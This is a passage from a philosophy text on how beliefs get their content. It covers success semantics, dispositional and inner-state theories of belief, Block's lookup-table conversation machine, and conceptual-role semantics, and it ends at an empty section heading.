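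Other philosophers deal with desires differently. David Papineau appeals to biological functions, while Dokic and Engel deny that there can be an independent account of what satisfies a desire. If Dokic and Engel are right, success semantics can't explain the content of beliefs in terms of desires whose content is already fixed. At most it can describe how the contents of beliefs and desires depend on each other.

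### Obstacles nobody thought of

Suppose Anna doesn't know that her brother put a lock on the fridge this morning. There is beer inside, and her beliefs about the beer and the kitchen are all true, but she doesn't get a drink. Robert Brandom made this kind of objection in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994). Dokic and Engel quote him as saying that "ignorance is no less a threat than error" to the guarantee of success. Someone may fail to lift a glass because of glue on the table. Her attempt shows only that she didn't believe there was glue, not that she believed there was none. John Perry adds that reaching for a glass of water works only if gravity has roughly its usual strength, and it would be strange to credit everyone who does it with a belief about gravity.

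Whyte replies that an agent also believes that nothing will get in the way. If something does, this "no-impediment belief" is false, so the failure no longer shows that an agent can fail while acting on true beliefs. Nanay argues that the reply fails whichever way Whyte defines such a belief. If it is the belief a person needs to be motivated to act, it is too weak, because people often act when they think they merely have a chance of succeeding, and that belief can be true even if they fail. If it is whatever further belief would make success certain, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition, and the principle is empty.

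González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, thinks the charge of emptiness is hasty. Even if it is trivial in each case that the whole set of beliefs guarantees success, we can compare cases to find out what one belief contributes. That seems right, so the more serious question is whether such comparisons can isolate a single belief's truth condition.

Dokic and Engel defend the principle with an analogy to knowledge. If I look out of the window and see that it is raining, I am in a position to know that my eyes are working, even though I probably haven't thought about them. They call this implicit knowledge, and they suggest that actions can provide it too. If I am intentionally doing something that an obstacle would prevent, then I at least implicitly know that the obstacle isn't there. When Anna takes a beer from an unlocked fridge, she is in a position to know that there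 is no lock. She doesn't need to form this belief before she acts, or at all, so the principle doesn't overload her mind with beliefs about locks, glue and gravity.

But the objection is about actions that fail, and González de Prado Salas points out that the implicit knowledge Dokic and Engel describe comes only when an action succeeds. When the lock stops Anna, her experience doesn't put her in a position to know that there is no lock. If it justifies any belief, it justifies the true belief that something has gone wrong. To protect the principle, Dokic and Engel need a false belief that explains her failure, and their account doesn't supply one. This seems to me a decisive objection to their reply.

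González de Prado Salas has a further argument, which works even if agents do have beliefs that rule out every obstacle. Suppose someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. She could use it to cook pasta, which will fail if the pasta is rotten, or to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C, which will fail if the water is salty enough to boil at a higher temperature. Each obstacle affects only one of the actions, so comparing them keeps both obstacles out of the content of her belief. But both actions would fail if someone knocked over the pot, or if very low air pressure made the water boil at a much lower temperature. A third action might avoid these obstacles, but there may be others that all three share. A young child or an animal can do only a few things with any one belief, so we may run out of actions to compare before we have excluded every obstacle. The content of the belief would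 then include, for example, that nobody will knock over the pot.

If we instead subtract every condition that is also necessary for actions unrelated to the belief, we remove too much. Anna's belief that there is beer in the fridge can be true only if there is a fridge. But her trips for milk also need a fridge, so we would wrongly subtract its existence from the content of her belief.

Blackburn gives up the guarantee and claims only that when an action succeeds, and not by accident, the truth of the belief helps to explain why. He also applies the idea to parts of beliefs rather than whole beliefs. On his formula, a part of a belief refers to a thing if and only if, when actions based on beliefs with that part succeed, they typically do so "at least partly because of something about" the thing. Suppose Anna's beliefs about where the beer is, where the milk is and how to keep fish fresh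 all share a part. When she acts on them successfully, she succeeds partly because of something about the fridge, so the shared part refers to the fridge. The lock is no longer a counterexample, because the formula is only about successes.

Obstacles are still a problem for Blackburn's version, because their absence also helps to explain success. A bird that catches insects in flight succeeds partly because of the state of the air, yet it presumably represents the insect, not the air. Blackburn suggests setting aside general background conditions, such as oxygen and gravity. But González de Prado Salas replies that the state of the air may matter when the bird catches insects and not when it looks for worms under water, so it isn't a background condition of everything the bird does. We can't simply leave the air out of the explanation either, because what an explanation should mention depends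 on who wants it, and someone who studies flight would mention the air. Blackburn's version handles the lock better than Whyte's does, but it needs a standard for good explanations that doesn't depend on what we already take the bird to represent.

### Idle beliefs and lucky mistakes

Many beliefs never lead to any action. Anna may believe that some Roman emperor had a limp and never use the belief. Dokic and Engel reply that the principle covers the actions a belief would lead to, as well as those it does lead to. In a quiz, Anna's belief would help her win if the emperor did have a limp. Ramsey made a similar point when he compared beliefs to arsenic, which is poisonous even if it never kills anyone.

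This reply has limits, because there may be nothing definite that the person would do. González de Prado Salas imagines someone in the eleventh century who has beliefs about chairs but can't easily conceive of using a chair without gravity. If we need such actions to show that her beliefs aren't partly about gravity, we have to go beyond her actual dispositions, and different ways of doing so give her beliefs different contents.

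Blackburn's formula has an advantage with beliefs that are never acted on. Anna may never act on a belief that there is a fridge at the South Pole, but its parts also occur in beliefs she acts on every day, and they can get their reference from those beliefs. Blackburn would still need to explain how the parts combine into something true or false. Ramsey's example of Brutus and Caesar shows that the same parts can make different beliefs.

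False beliefs can also lead to success. González de Prado Salas describes someone who wants to catch a four o'clock train. She thinks it leaves at five, but her watch is an hour fast, so she arrives on time. Ramsey's formula had the same problem with the chicken that avoids harmless caterpillars and so escapes a fox. Whyte, like Dokic and Engel, answers that a false belief may lead to success on one occasion, but only a true one could do so in all the actions it might lead to. If the traveller tells a friend with an accurate watch that the train leaves at five, the friend will miss it. This seems a good answer to the problem of luck, but it makes the theory depend even more on the range of things an agent would do.

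### The states that immediately guide action

Nanay thinks these difficulties arise because Whyte applied the theory to all beliefs, which Ramsey never did. Nanay restricts it to the states that immediately precede an action and guide it, which he calls pragmatic representations. Someone who reaches for an apple must represent its position to reach in the right direction, its size to open her hand far enough, and its weight to lift with the right force. Such a representation can be correct or incorrect. Animals that chase prey must have them too, which brings the theory back to creatures like Ramsey's chicken.

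Nanay argues that pragmatic representations aren't beliefs. At some science museums, visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, then throw a basketball at a basket. At first they throw too far to the left, but after several attempts they learn to hit the basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. While they relearn it, the basket looks the same to them and their beliefs about where it is don't change, but something that guides the throw does change. Nanay concludes that whatever changes can't be a belief, because it doesn't respond to the beliefs it would have to be based on.

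He also replaces the guarantee of success with a higher probability of it. The basic idea is that a condition C is the correctness condition of a pragmatic representation if

P(success | C) > P(success | not C)

whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Getting the apple's position right makes it more likely that she will grasp it, whatever she believes about other things. It doesn't guarantee success, because the apple could explode when she touches it. So neither the rubbish in her head nor an unforeseen obstacle refutes the theory.

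A representation that guides someone in grasping an apple also makes her more likely to succeed in reaching for it, which is part of grasping it. Nanay therefore adds that the relevant action must not be a proper part of any other action whose success the representation makes more likely. Lifting the apple doesn't count as such an action, because someone with a correct representation for grasping it may still be wrong about how to lift it.

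The resulting contents are modest. If Judy slaps Archibald Leach, she also slaps Cary Grant, because they are the same man. Nanay accepts that the same pragmatic representation would guide both slaps. It represents where the man's face is and how far it is from her hand, while her beliefs and earlier intentions represent who he is.

Even these modest contents may be indeterminate. González de Prado Salas considers a frog that represents a fly as at a certain spot and shoots out its tongue towards that spot. If the frog is in the northern hemisphere, its chance of success is higher when the fly is there too. Its chance is also higher when the fly is slightly to the right of the spot than when the fly is anywhere else in the universe, since the tongue may stray a little. So Nanay's formula allows several correctness conditions, some of them incompatible. We might choose the condition that raises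 the probability most, but then the content would again include the absence of obstacles, such as gusts of wind and falling leaves.

The second comparison depends on assuming that the fly could be anywhere in the universe. If the fly is almost certainly near the spot, its being slightly to the right may make success less likely. Nanay recognises that probabilities can depend on what we hold fixed, but he specifies only that the result must not depend on the rest of the agent's mind. He would also need to specify which situations in the world to compare.

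Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, ask how a psychologist could test such a theory. They restate Whyte's principle for perception, so that the truth condition of the perception immediately preceding an action is whatever makes the action more likely to fulfil any desire with which the perception combines. This reintroduces desires, and Nanay says almost nothing about their content. It also requires psychologists to find out what people perceive. Foxall and Pinheiro suggest using Daniel Dennett's method, in which people put their beliefs about their experiences into words, and researchers treat the words as data. The researchers could then predict what people will do and check the predictions. On this approach, beliefs remain indispensable to the study of pragmatic representations, even if they don't immediately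 guide action.

The goggles are a problem for this method. People who have just taken them off can report where they believe the basket is, but on Nanay's account this isn't the location that guides their throw. Researchers could instead infer the guiding location from the throws. Foxall and Pinheiro warn that if a representation is too fine-grained to report, psychologists would only be inferring it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Researchers might avoid this circularity by using some throws to infer the location and others to test it. For example, they could estimate from a few throws how far the represented location is from the real one, then move the basket and predict where the next throw will land.

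## Behavioural dispositions and the inner states that cause behaviour

Someone who has just taken off distorting goggles keeps throwing a ball to one side of a basket. A psychologist can use this pattern to predict the next throw without claiming that something inside the thrower represents the basket's position and causes the pattern. The same distinction applies to beliefs. If Anna believes that there is beer in the fridge, she tends to go there when she wants a beer, and to say "yes" if someone asks whether there is any. Dispositionalists think that having the belief consists in having such tendencies. Their opponents think that the belief is an inner state that causes this behaviour. P. M. S. Hacker rejects both views in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, where he denies that believing is a feeling, a mental state or a disposition.

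The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the difference with an imaginary alien called Rudolfo, who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan and behaves just as a human would. Nobody knows what is inside his head. A dispositionalist can still say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. Someone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of inner state would first have to look inside him for that state.

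### Acting as if something were true

Ramsey's editor, R. B. Braithwaite, gave an early dispositional analysis in "The Nature of Believing" (1932–3). On his account, someone believes a proposition if they entertain it (have it in mind, whether or not they accept it) and are disposed to act as if it were true. H. H. Price examines this analysis in *The Dispositional Analysis*, from his Gifford Lectures, and explains why it must include entertaining the proposition. Many people long acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were healthy, but they couldn't have believed this before anyone had the concept of a vitamin.

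Price finds it hard to say what "as if it were true" means. If it means "as someone who believes it would act", the analysis is circular. But it can't mean "as would suit a world in which it is true", because most people who believe that Vladivostok is a large town would be acting the same way if it were a tiny village. Considering only situations in which the truth of the proposition matters to what the person is doing doesn't solve the problem. A man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may still eat one because he thinks it is a mushroom. To explain why he ate it, we have to mention this other belief, so we are using the concept of belief to analyse belief.

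Price's solution develops a remark of Ramsey's. When we come to believe something, we add it to our stock of premises and are disposed to use it when deciding what to do. Someone who believes that the bus will be crowded may arrive early, cycle or walk. The account allows several beliefs to combine in one action, and Price thinks it removes the circularity. It is less useful as a theory of content, because someone who uses a proposition as a premise is already in a state with that content.

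Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), defines belief and desire together. Roughly, to believe that *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if *p* and one's other beliefs were true. To desire that *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about if one's beliefs were true. The toadstool case is no longer a problem, since the man's action would have given him a good breakfast if he had been right about what was on his plate. Stalnaker's definition of belief resembles Whyte's principle, but Whyte takes an inner state and asks what its truth condition is, while Stalnaker explains what it is to have a belief.

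Stalnaker identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so beliefs that are true in the same worlds have the same content. In Boden and Mellor's *What is Computational Psychology?*, Hugh Mellor gives the example of "it's raining" and a sentence that negates it four times. The two are true in the same worlds, yet Mellor believed the short one before he had worked out on his fingers that the long one was equivalent to it. Stalnaker's usual reply to such cases is that the person already has the belief about the weather but doesn't yet know that the long sentence expresses it.

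### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett explains belief in terms of overall patterns of behaviour, rather than matching each belief with its own dispositions. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use physics to predict a diver's path to the water. From the design stance, we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill because we know what the heart is for. From the intentional stance, we predict that Heddy will board up her windows and stock up on provisions by assuming that she is rational and believes a hurricane may be coming. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is complex and hard to predict from the physical or design stance, but falls into patterns that the intentional stance captures fairly simply and accurately.

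It follows that a good enough chess machine could believe that its opponent won't sacrifice a rook for a pawn, and Dennett accepts this. He still thinks that beliefs are more than useful fictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental representation, he calls himself a "moderate" realist because the patterns in behaviour are really there. The encyclopedia's entry on belief compares beliefs, on this sort of view, to the equator. There is no red stripe across the Congo, but it is still true that the Congo lies on the equator.

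But if Heddy's belief is a pattern in what she does and would do, it is hard to see how it could also cause her to board up her windows. Some philosophers accepted that it doesn't. As Ned Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Gilbert Ryle thought that a brittle glass is just one that breaks easily, and that its brittleness doesn't cause it to break. On this view, when we attribute a disposition to someone, we are only saying what they would do in certain circumstances.

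### Armstrong's inner maps

David Armstrong thought that a belief is a state of the believer, much as the structure of a glass, which makes it break easily, is a state of the glass. The belief persists while she is asleep and helps to cause what she does when she wakes up. In the conclusion of *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he describes beliefs about particular matters as structures in the mind that "map" reality, including the believer's own mind. He treats general beliefs, such as the belief that all arsenic is poisonous, as dispositions. This is close to the distinction Ramsey drew in 1929 between maps and rules for judging.

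Armstrong uses the map to explain how believing something differs from merely entertaining it. Suppose a woman hears a noise at night and thinks of a burglar. She may have the same thought, and so the same map, whether or not she believes it. If she believes it, she steers by the map and reaches for the phone. If she only entertains it, she may go back to sleep. Braithwaite would also say that the difference lies in how she is disposed to act. But Armstrong holds that her mind contains a structure in both cases, and that the difference is whether it guides her.

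The simplest elements of the map still get their content from behaviour. Armstrong holds that they represent things of a certain sort because they spring from the believer's capacities to act selectively towards things of that sort. For example, someone may be able to pick out the ripe apples on a tree. She could use this capacity to eat them or to throw them away, so it doesn't depend on any one desire. But if the ripe apples are exactly the red ones, she has picked out the red ones too, and we can't yet tell whether her map represents ripe apples or red ones. So the claim that beliefs are inner states doesn't yet explain what fixes their content.

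### One action, many explanations

Price discusses a man who says he believes that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture. One evening he notices a smell in his cellar, goes in and strikes a match, and there is an explosion. As Braithwaite had recognised, whether this shows that he didn't really believe what he said depends on his purposes, or "needs". The table gives four explanations, the first three based on Price's discussion.

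| What he believes about the cellar | What he wants |
|---|---|
| it is full of gas, which will explode | to claim the insurance on the house |
| it is full of gas, which will explode | to get rid of a house whose architecture he hates |
| it has a harmless smell | to see where the smell is coming from |
| it is full of gas, which puts out flames | to watch the match go out |

More of his behaviour would help narrow these down. Someone who planned to claim the insurance might have moved his silver out first. But he might have moved it to polish it, and we can explain each further action in more than one way too. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach turned this into a standard objection to behaviourism. We can't say what a belief disposes someone to do without mentioning their desires and other beliefs, so we can't define each mental state by behaviour alone. Block adds that ordinary descriptions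 of behaviour are already mentalistic. The same motions might be a throw, or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause.

The whole range of a person's choices, including those she would make in situations that never arise, may not settle what she believes, because differences in belief and desire can offset each other exactly. Suppose Clara believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain. She would lose 1 unit of value by getting wet, and carrying an umbrella would lose her 0.5 units whatever the weather. If she leaves the umbrella at home, her expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which is more than 0.5, so she takes it.

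Dora believes to degree only 0.2 that it will rain. But everything that happens to her in the rain matters four times as much as it does to Clara, and everything that happens in dry weather matters a quarter as much. If she leaves her umbrella at home, her expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If she carries it, her expected loss is (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 0.125) = 0.5. These are the same figures as Clara's, and this is no accident. An expected value adds up degrees of belief multiplied by values, and if an outcome is worth *v* to Clara, then

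- in the rain, 0.2 × 4*v* = 0.8 × *v*
- in dry weather, 0.8 × *v*/4 = 0.2 × *v*

So as long as their actions don't affect the weather, Clara and Dora would make the same choice in every situation, although one of them expects rain and the other doesn't. An experimenter who used Ramsey's method with money prizes, and assumed that a pound is worth as much in the rain as in dry weather, would measure a degree of belief of 0.8 for both women. The assumption is true of Clara and false of Dora, but the experimenter couldn't tell this from their choices.

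### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis accepted that behaviour leaves too many possibilities open, and proposed further constraints. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974) he imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes and desires. One constraint, rationality, is that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, charity, is that they should be reasonable for someone who had lived Karl's life, so they can include mistakes that his evidence would understandably lead him to make.

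Clara and Dora are equally rational, so we can't use rationality to choose between the two accounts of the woman with the umbrella, but we can use charity. If the woman has seen dark clouds and heard a bad forecast, she ought to expect rain, and it would be very strange to value a pound sixteen times as much in the rain as in dry weather, so we should interpret her as Clara. Charity also counts against the last row of the table, unless someone had taught the man that gas puts out flames.

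A further case from Price shows that we can't apply rationality to one action at a time. The man may know that the cellar is full of gas, want no explosion, and strike the match because he has lost his head. We should then say that he had the belief but acted badly on it, and look for an interpretation that makes sense of most of what he does.

The other rows are harder to choose between, because each gives the man beliefs and desires that a reasonable, or at least ordinary, person might have. It would help to know whether he had ever smelt gas before and whether he was in debt. But these are facts about his past, and two people with the same dispositions may have different pasts. If we use charity to choose between interpretations, we no longer claim that dispositions alone fix content.

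Some rival contents differ only in what they imply about situations a person will never encounter. Everything the man does might fit equally well with the belief that gas explodes when lit and the belief that it explodes when lit before the year 3000 but turns to snow when lit after that. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis rules out the second kind of content by requiring naturalness. Other things being equal, we should attribute beliefs about properties that mark real similarities between things, rather than about gerrymandered ones.

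Naturalness doesn't help as much with Ramsey's chicken, which might believe that the caterpillars are poisonous or that they contain a certain toxin. Containing the toxin is at least as natural a property as being poisonous to chickens, since many different chemicals could make something poisonous to them. If naturalness decided what the chicken believes, its belief would probably be about chemistry. Lewis's constraints seem to exclude the wildest interpretations but leave many of the close rivals. Dennett would accept that sometimes there is no fact about which rival is right. Stalnaker adds a condition about what causes the belief when things go well, so even his theory doesn't rely on dispositions alone.

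### Block's table of answers

Block raises a different problem by describing a machine that has all the right behavioural dispositions but, he argues, no thoughts. Programmers first list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A judge then converses with the machine by typing for an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's second remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on.

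The machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. This person's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them. Block's stated target is a definition of intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason, so the example applies to belief as well. He also extends it to robots. If a robot's senses can register only so much detail, it can receive only a finite number of sequences of stimuli in a given time, and the programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each.

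An obvious objection is that no such machine could exist. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge types half the sentences, this machine must still store (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, conversations.

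Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If having thoughts just is having certain behavioural capacities, nothing of any size could have the capacities without the thoughts. He adds that a similar machine might be feasible with a smaller vocabulary and clever programming, especially if it only had to do as well as most people, who misread sentences and get bored. He also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would allow unlimited storage. That is very speculative, but he doesn't need it to refute a claim about what thought is.

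His answer has less force against someone who claims only that, in the actual world, anything that behaves like us in every situation will have beliefs. That could be true because nothing real could behave like us by looking up stored answers. But a dispositionalist who defines belief to exclude behaviour that comes from a stored list has accepted Block's main point, since this is a condition on what happens inside the system. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block stipulates that the machine's replies all make sense, so Ben-Yami would have to find some other fault in its behaviour.

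Block doesn't say which inner processes thought requires, only that looking up answers isn't enough. Rudolfo could therefore have beliefs even if his head worked quite differently from ours. Armstrong's map suggests that the machine lacks a single state that produces a belief's various effects. If a woman believes that London is crowded, one state leads her to say so, to avoid the Underground at rush hour and to book a hotel early. In the machine, the remarks that express this belief are spread over an enormous number of separate conversations, and they are connected by what the programmers believed about London rather than by anything in the machine.

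### Schwitzgebel's wider dispositions

Behavioural dispositions may not be necessary for belief either. A paralysed person still has beliefs, and a citizen of Moscow in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and tell nobody. We could say that he would have spoken up in a freer country, but it may be simpler to appeal to what he privately thought and felt. Price had already suggested, in *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis* from the Gifford Lectures, that belief is a "multiform disposition" and that overt action is only one way it shows itself.

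Eric Schwitzgebel develops this idea in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002). He thinks each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions we tend to associate with it. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes going to the fridge for a beer, feeling surprised if there isn't any, and concluding that there is beer in the house. Nobody could list the whole cluster, just as nobody could list everything a smart person is disposed to do. Someone has the belief if their dispositions fit the stereotype well enough.

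Because people can partly fit a stereotype, Schwitzgebel allows for cases in between believing and not believing. In one of Price's examples, which would count as such a case, he says, even to himself, that he is quite sure a friend will return a valuable book, but he writes his name and address in it before lending it. Schwitzgebel claims that his view handles such cases better than the view that belief requires an inner representation. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that neither the wider range of dispositions nor the appeal to stereotypes rescues dispositionalism.

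Schwitzgebel's account of believing doesn't explain what fixes content. The stereotype includes surprise that there is no *beer* and the conclusion that there is *beer* in the house, so the account assumes that some states are about beer. This is no objection to his project, since he gives up trying to reduce beliefs to behaviour.

Schwitzgebel can also use the wider dispositions to deny that Block's machine has beliefs. The machine may type that it is surprised, or that there must be beer in the house, but it presumably doesn't feel surprise or draw that conclusion. But to defend this, Schwitzgebel would have to appeal to how the machine produces its replies, since the replies are just what a surprised person would type.

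## Content as a state's role in thought

Ned Block argues that his conversation machine has no thoughts, even though it gives sensible replies. Among other things, it lacks any state that works the way a belief does. Anna's belief that there is beer in the fridge combines with her desire for a drink and leads her to go to the kitchen. It also combines with her belief that her brother is coming to stay, and leads her to expect an empty fridge by Sunday. *Conceptual-role semantics*, also known as functional-role semantics, is the theory that a state gets its content from this sort of role in perception, reasoning and decisions. Block defends a version of it in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986).

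The role includes effects the state would have in other circumstances, as well as those it actually has. But some effects don't count. Block (1997) notes in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that happy thoughts may be good for someone's health, but that this has nothing to do with what the thoughts are about.

### From "and" to "cat"

The theory works best for words like "and". Suppose a thinker uses a symbol, #. According to Harman's *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999), # means "and" if she immediately infers P # Q from P and Q together, and immediately infers both P and Q from P # Q. If # meant "or", she would infer P # Q from P alone, but she couldn't infer P from P # Q.

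For "not", Harman requires that the negation of P be inconsistent with P and that anything else inconsistent with P imply it. The second condition is needed because "the apple is green all over" is inconsistent with "the apple is red all over" without being its negation. It fails that condition because "the apple is blue all over" is also inconsistent with the apple's being red all over, but doesn't imply that the apple is green.

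The word "infer" may already presuppose that the thinker's states have content. Block shows how to describe a role as a pattern of causes instead. Suppose a thinker's brain contains the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if … then" if the sentence has effects like these:

- Together with "Felix is a cat", it tends to produce "Felix is an animal".
- Together with "Felix is not an animal", it tends to produce "Felix is not a cat" and to prevent "Felix is a cat".
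- Together with the question "Is Felix an animal?", it tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat".

Someone could check for this pattern without knowing what any of the symbols meant.

Block assumes here that thoughts have parts, which can recur in other thoughts as words do in sentences. His reason is that a brain could hardly have a separate, unstructured state for every thought a person can have. For example, anyone can entertain the thought that one 12-digit number times another equals some 24-digit number. Block estimates that the number of such thoughts has about 46 digits, while the number of seconds since the beginning of time has only about 18.

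If thoughts have parts, the regular roles belong to the parts. Harman points out that the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has a definite content but no obvious use. It gets its content from concepts, such as bathing, that also occur in more useful thoughts.

Brian Loar doubted that beliefs need to have such parts. Beliefs of the form "Q and R" might have in common only their relations to other beliefs. Harman reconstructs the doubt with a belief P that implies both Q and R, which together imply P. P might be the belief that Q and R, or it might be a simple belief, while Q is "P or S" and R is "P or not-S". The three beliefs imply one another in the same way in both cases, so perhaps nothing makes P the complex one. Harman replies that people often accept a conclusion because it is an instance of a generalisation they believe. If so, the structure of their beliefs helps to explain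 their reasoning and isn't just our way of describing it.

"Cat" is harder to define by its role in inference than "and". If we use inferences that seem to follow from its meaning, such as that a cat is an animal, the same definition fits "dog". We could add that a cat is not a dog. This distinguishes the two words for one speaker, but it doesn't tell us which of another speaker's words means "cat", because her word for dogs fits the same description. Adding that cats usually purr would help, but then someone who has never heard of purring has a different concept of a cat, and it is hard to know when to stop adding inferences. Many philosophers would say that the inference from "tiger" to "animal" belongs to the meaning of "tiger", while the inference to "dangerous" is just information about tigers. W. V. Quine argued that there is no principled way to draw this line, and Block doesn't rely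 on it.

Block's experience of learning physics suggests that a word can have a meaning without a definition. He learned how "force" and "mass" were related to each other and how to use them to solve problems, but he never learned to define them in words he already knew.

"And" also differs from "cat" in that it doesn't stand for anything, as Ramsey argued about "not", so its content may consist entirely of inferences. "Cat" applies to cats, and an inference from one sentence to another doesn't obviously connect either sentence with a cat.

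### Long and short roles

Harman makes this connection by letting a concept's role extend into the world. A concept is the concept of food, for example, partly because an animal uses it to recognise food and then eats what it has recognised. If the animal tries to eat something else, it has made a mistake. Harman thinks we can call this a mistake only because we have some idea of what happens when nothing goes wrong.

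He compares the animal to a device that picks up radar signals from enemy planes, calculates where the planes will be and aims guns at them. The device represents the planes even if the guns miss. It also represents them when engineers test it in a laboratory without radar or guns, because the engineers have in mind how it would normally work. If they had a different idea of its normal surroundings, they couldn't describe it as representing planes.

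Harman also uses normal surroundings to answer the Twin Earth case. An Earthling who lands in an ocean there and thinks that he is surrounded by water is wrong, because the normal surroundings for his concept are on Earth. If he stays long enough, his normal surroundings will be on Twin Earth, and the thoughts he expresses with "water" will be about XYZ. Harman admits that any date for this change would be somewhat arbitrary. He also says that if a duplicate of an Earthling came into existence in space by chance, it would be arbitrary whether we took its thoughts to be about H2O or XYZ.

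This makes it hard to see how Harman's theory could explain original content. The radar device seems to represent planes only because people use it to shoot them down. If a person's thoughts are about water only because we choose to treat Earth as normal, the content of those thoughts also depends on an interpreter. To avoid this, Harman would need some fact that makes Earth normal for that person whatever we choose, such as where she learned the concept.

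Block's roles begin with stimulation of the sense organs and end with bodily movements. He calls these roles "short-armed" and Harman's "long-armed", and suspects that the long ones contain an ordinary theory of reference. Suppose someone overhears a conversation about Aristotle and misunderstands most of it. She can still refer to Aristotle, so Harman's role would have to run from her to the speakers, and back through their sources to Aristotle. If we remove the part of this role outside her body, a short-armed role remains, and the part we removed looks like a causal theory of reference.

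### Two factors

Block therefore divides content into two factors, a short role and a relation between the state and what it refers to. Colin McGinn had proposed a theory of this kind in "The Structure of Content" (1982), with one factor for the state's role in explaining behaviour and another for its reference. Hartry Field and Loar held similar views. On a two-factor theory, McGinn can hold both of his views about Oscar and his twin, because their beliefs can have the same role while referring to different liquids.

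Block imagines that he and his duplicate on Twin Earth both notice that their trousers are on fire. Each is standing in front of a pool of what he calls "water", and each jumps in. They are thinking about different liquids, yet it would be odd to explain the two jumps differently.

Thoughts can also have the same truth condition but different roles, as the table shows.

| Thoughts | Same role? | Same truth condition? |
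|---|---|---|
| Block's and his duplicate's "water puts out fires" | yes | no |
| Block's and Anna's "I am about to be run over" | yes | no |
| Block's "I am about to be run over" and his "Ned Block is about to be run over" | no | yes |

If Block thinks he is Napoleon, he may believe that Ned Block is about to be run over and stay where he is.

*Narrow content*, which the thoughts in the first two rows share, depends only on what is inside the thinker. *Wide content* also depends on what the thinker refers to. Jerry Fodor objected that narrow content might not be content at all. Just as taking the colour away from redness doesn't leave colourless redness, taking the world away from content may leave nothing that deserves the name. Block is happy to call it a "determinant" of content instead. Carruthers's *Content for psychology* explains Fodor's own account of narrow content as a function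 from surroundings to truth conditions, so it has no truth condition until we specify the surroundings. Oscar and his twin share a function that yields a truth condition about H2O on Earth and one about XYZ on Twin Earth.

Block thinks psychology needs narrow content. He imagines a bus full of tourists, half from Earth and half from Twin Earth, whose genes and sensory stimulation don't differ in any relevant way. If we classify their attitudes by what they refer to, only the Earthlings prefer water to petrol, since the others have no thoughts about water. But nothing in the tourists' bodies accounts for this difference, and Block compares it to action at a distance. An externalist could reply that there is nothing magical about such differences, since a woman can become a widow without any change in her body. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the difference in the tourists' attitudes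 explains anything they do.

### Who shares a belief?

The problem of *holism* arises if every inference counts towards a state's role, because then probably no two people share a belief. Anna knows that beer attracts slugs and her brother doesn't, so they would draw different conclusions from the premise that there is beer in the fridge. On this version of the theory, they can't both believe it. Anna would also have lost her old beliefs about beer when she found out about the slugs.

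Some philosophers accept holism. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, takes an expression's meaning to be its role in the complete system of expressions. Others hold that only some inferences determine meaning. Christopher Peacocke starts with those that are "primitively compelling", such as the inference from "P and Q" to P, and Paul Horwich chooses the patterns that explain the rest of a word's use. Such inferences are easy to find for "and", but it is less clear that there are any for "beer".

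Block suggests treating contents as more or less similar, rather than as simply the same or different. Anna and her brother would then have very similar beliefs about the fridge, which may be all we need to explain why they both go there. But this similarity is hard to measure. If they both infer that there is something alcoholic in the fridge, they share that inference only if they mean much the same by "alcoholic", which depends on what else they infer. We could compare all of Anna's inferences with all of her brother's and match the words that play the most similar roles in them, but we would then have to rule out matching her "cat" with his "dog".

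Holism also makes it harder to explain how people understand new combinations of words. In an example that Block takes from Fodor and Ernest Lepore's 1992 book on holism, someone who thinks rattling snakes are especially dangerous infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake". Her reasons may not depend on anything she would infer from "this is rattling" or "this is a snake", so the phrase's role doesn't seem to follow from the roles of its words. Block replies that we can either leave this inference out of the meaning or include it in the roles of both "rattling" and "snake". In the second case, the roles of the words do determine the role of the phrase, but only because we have already put the phrase into them. Block accepts this because he is trying to say what meaning is, not how people work out what a phrase means.

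### From roles to truth conditions

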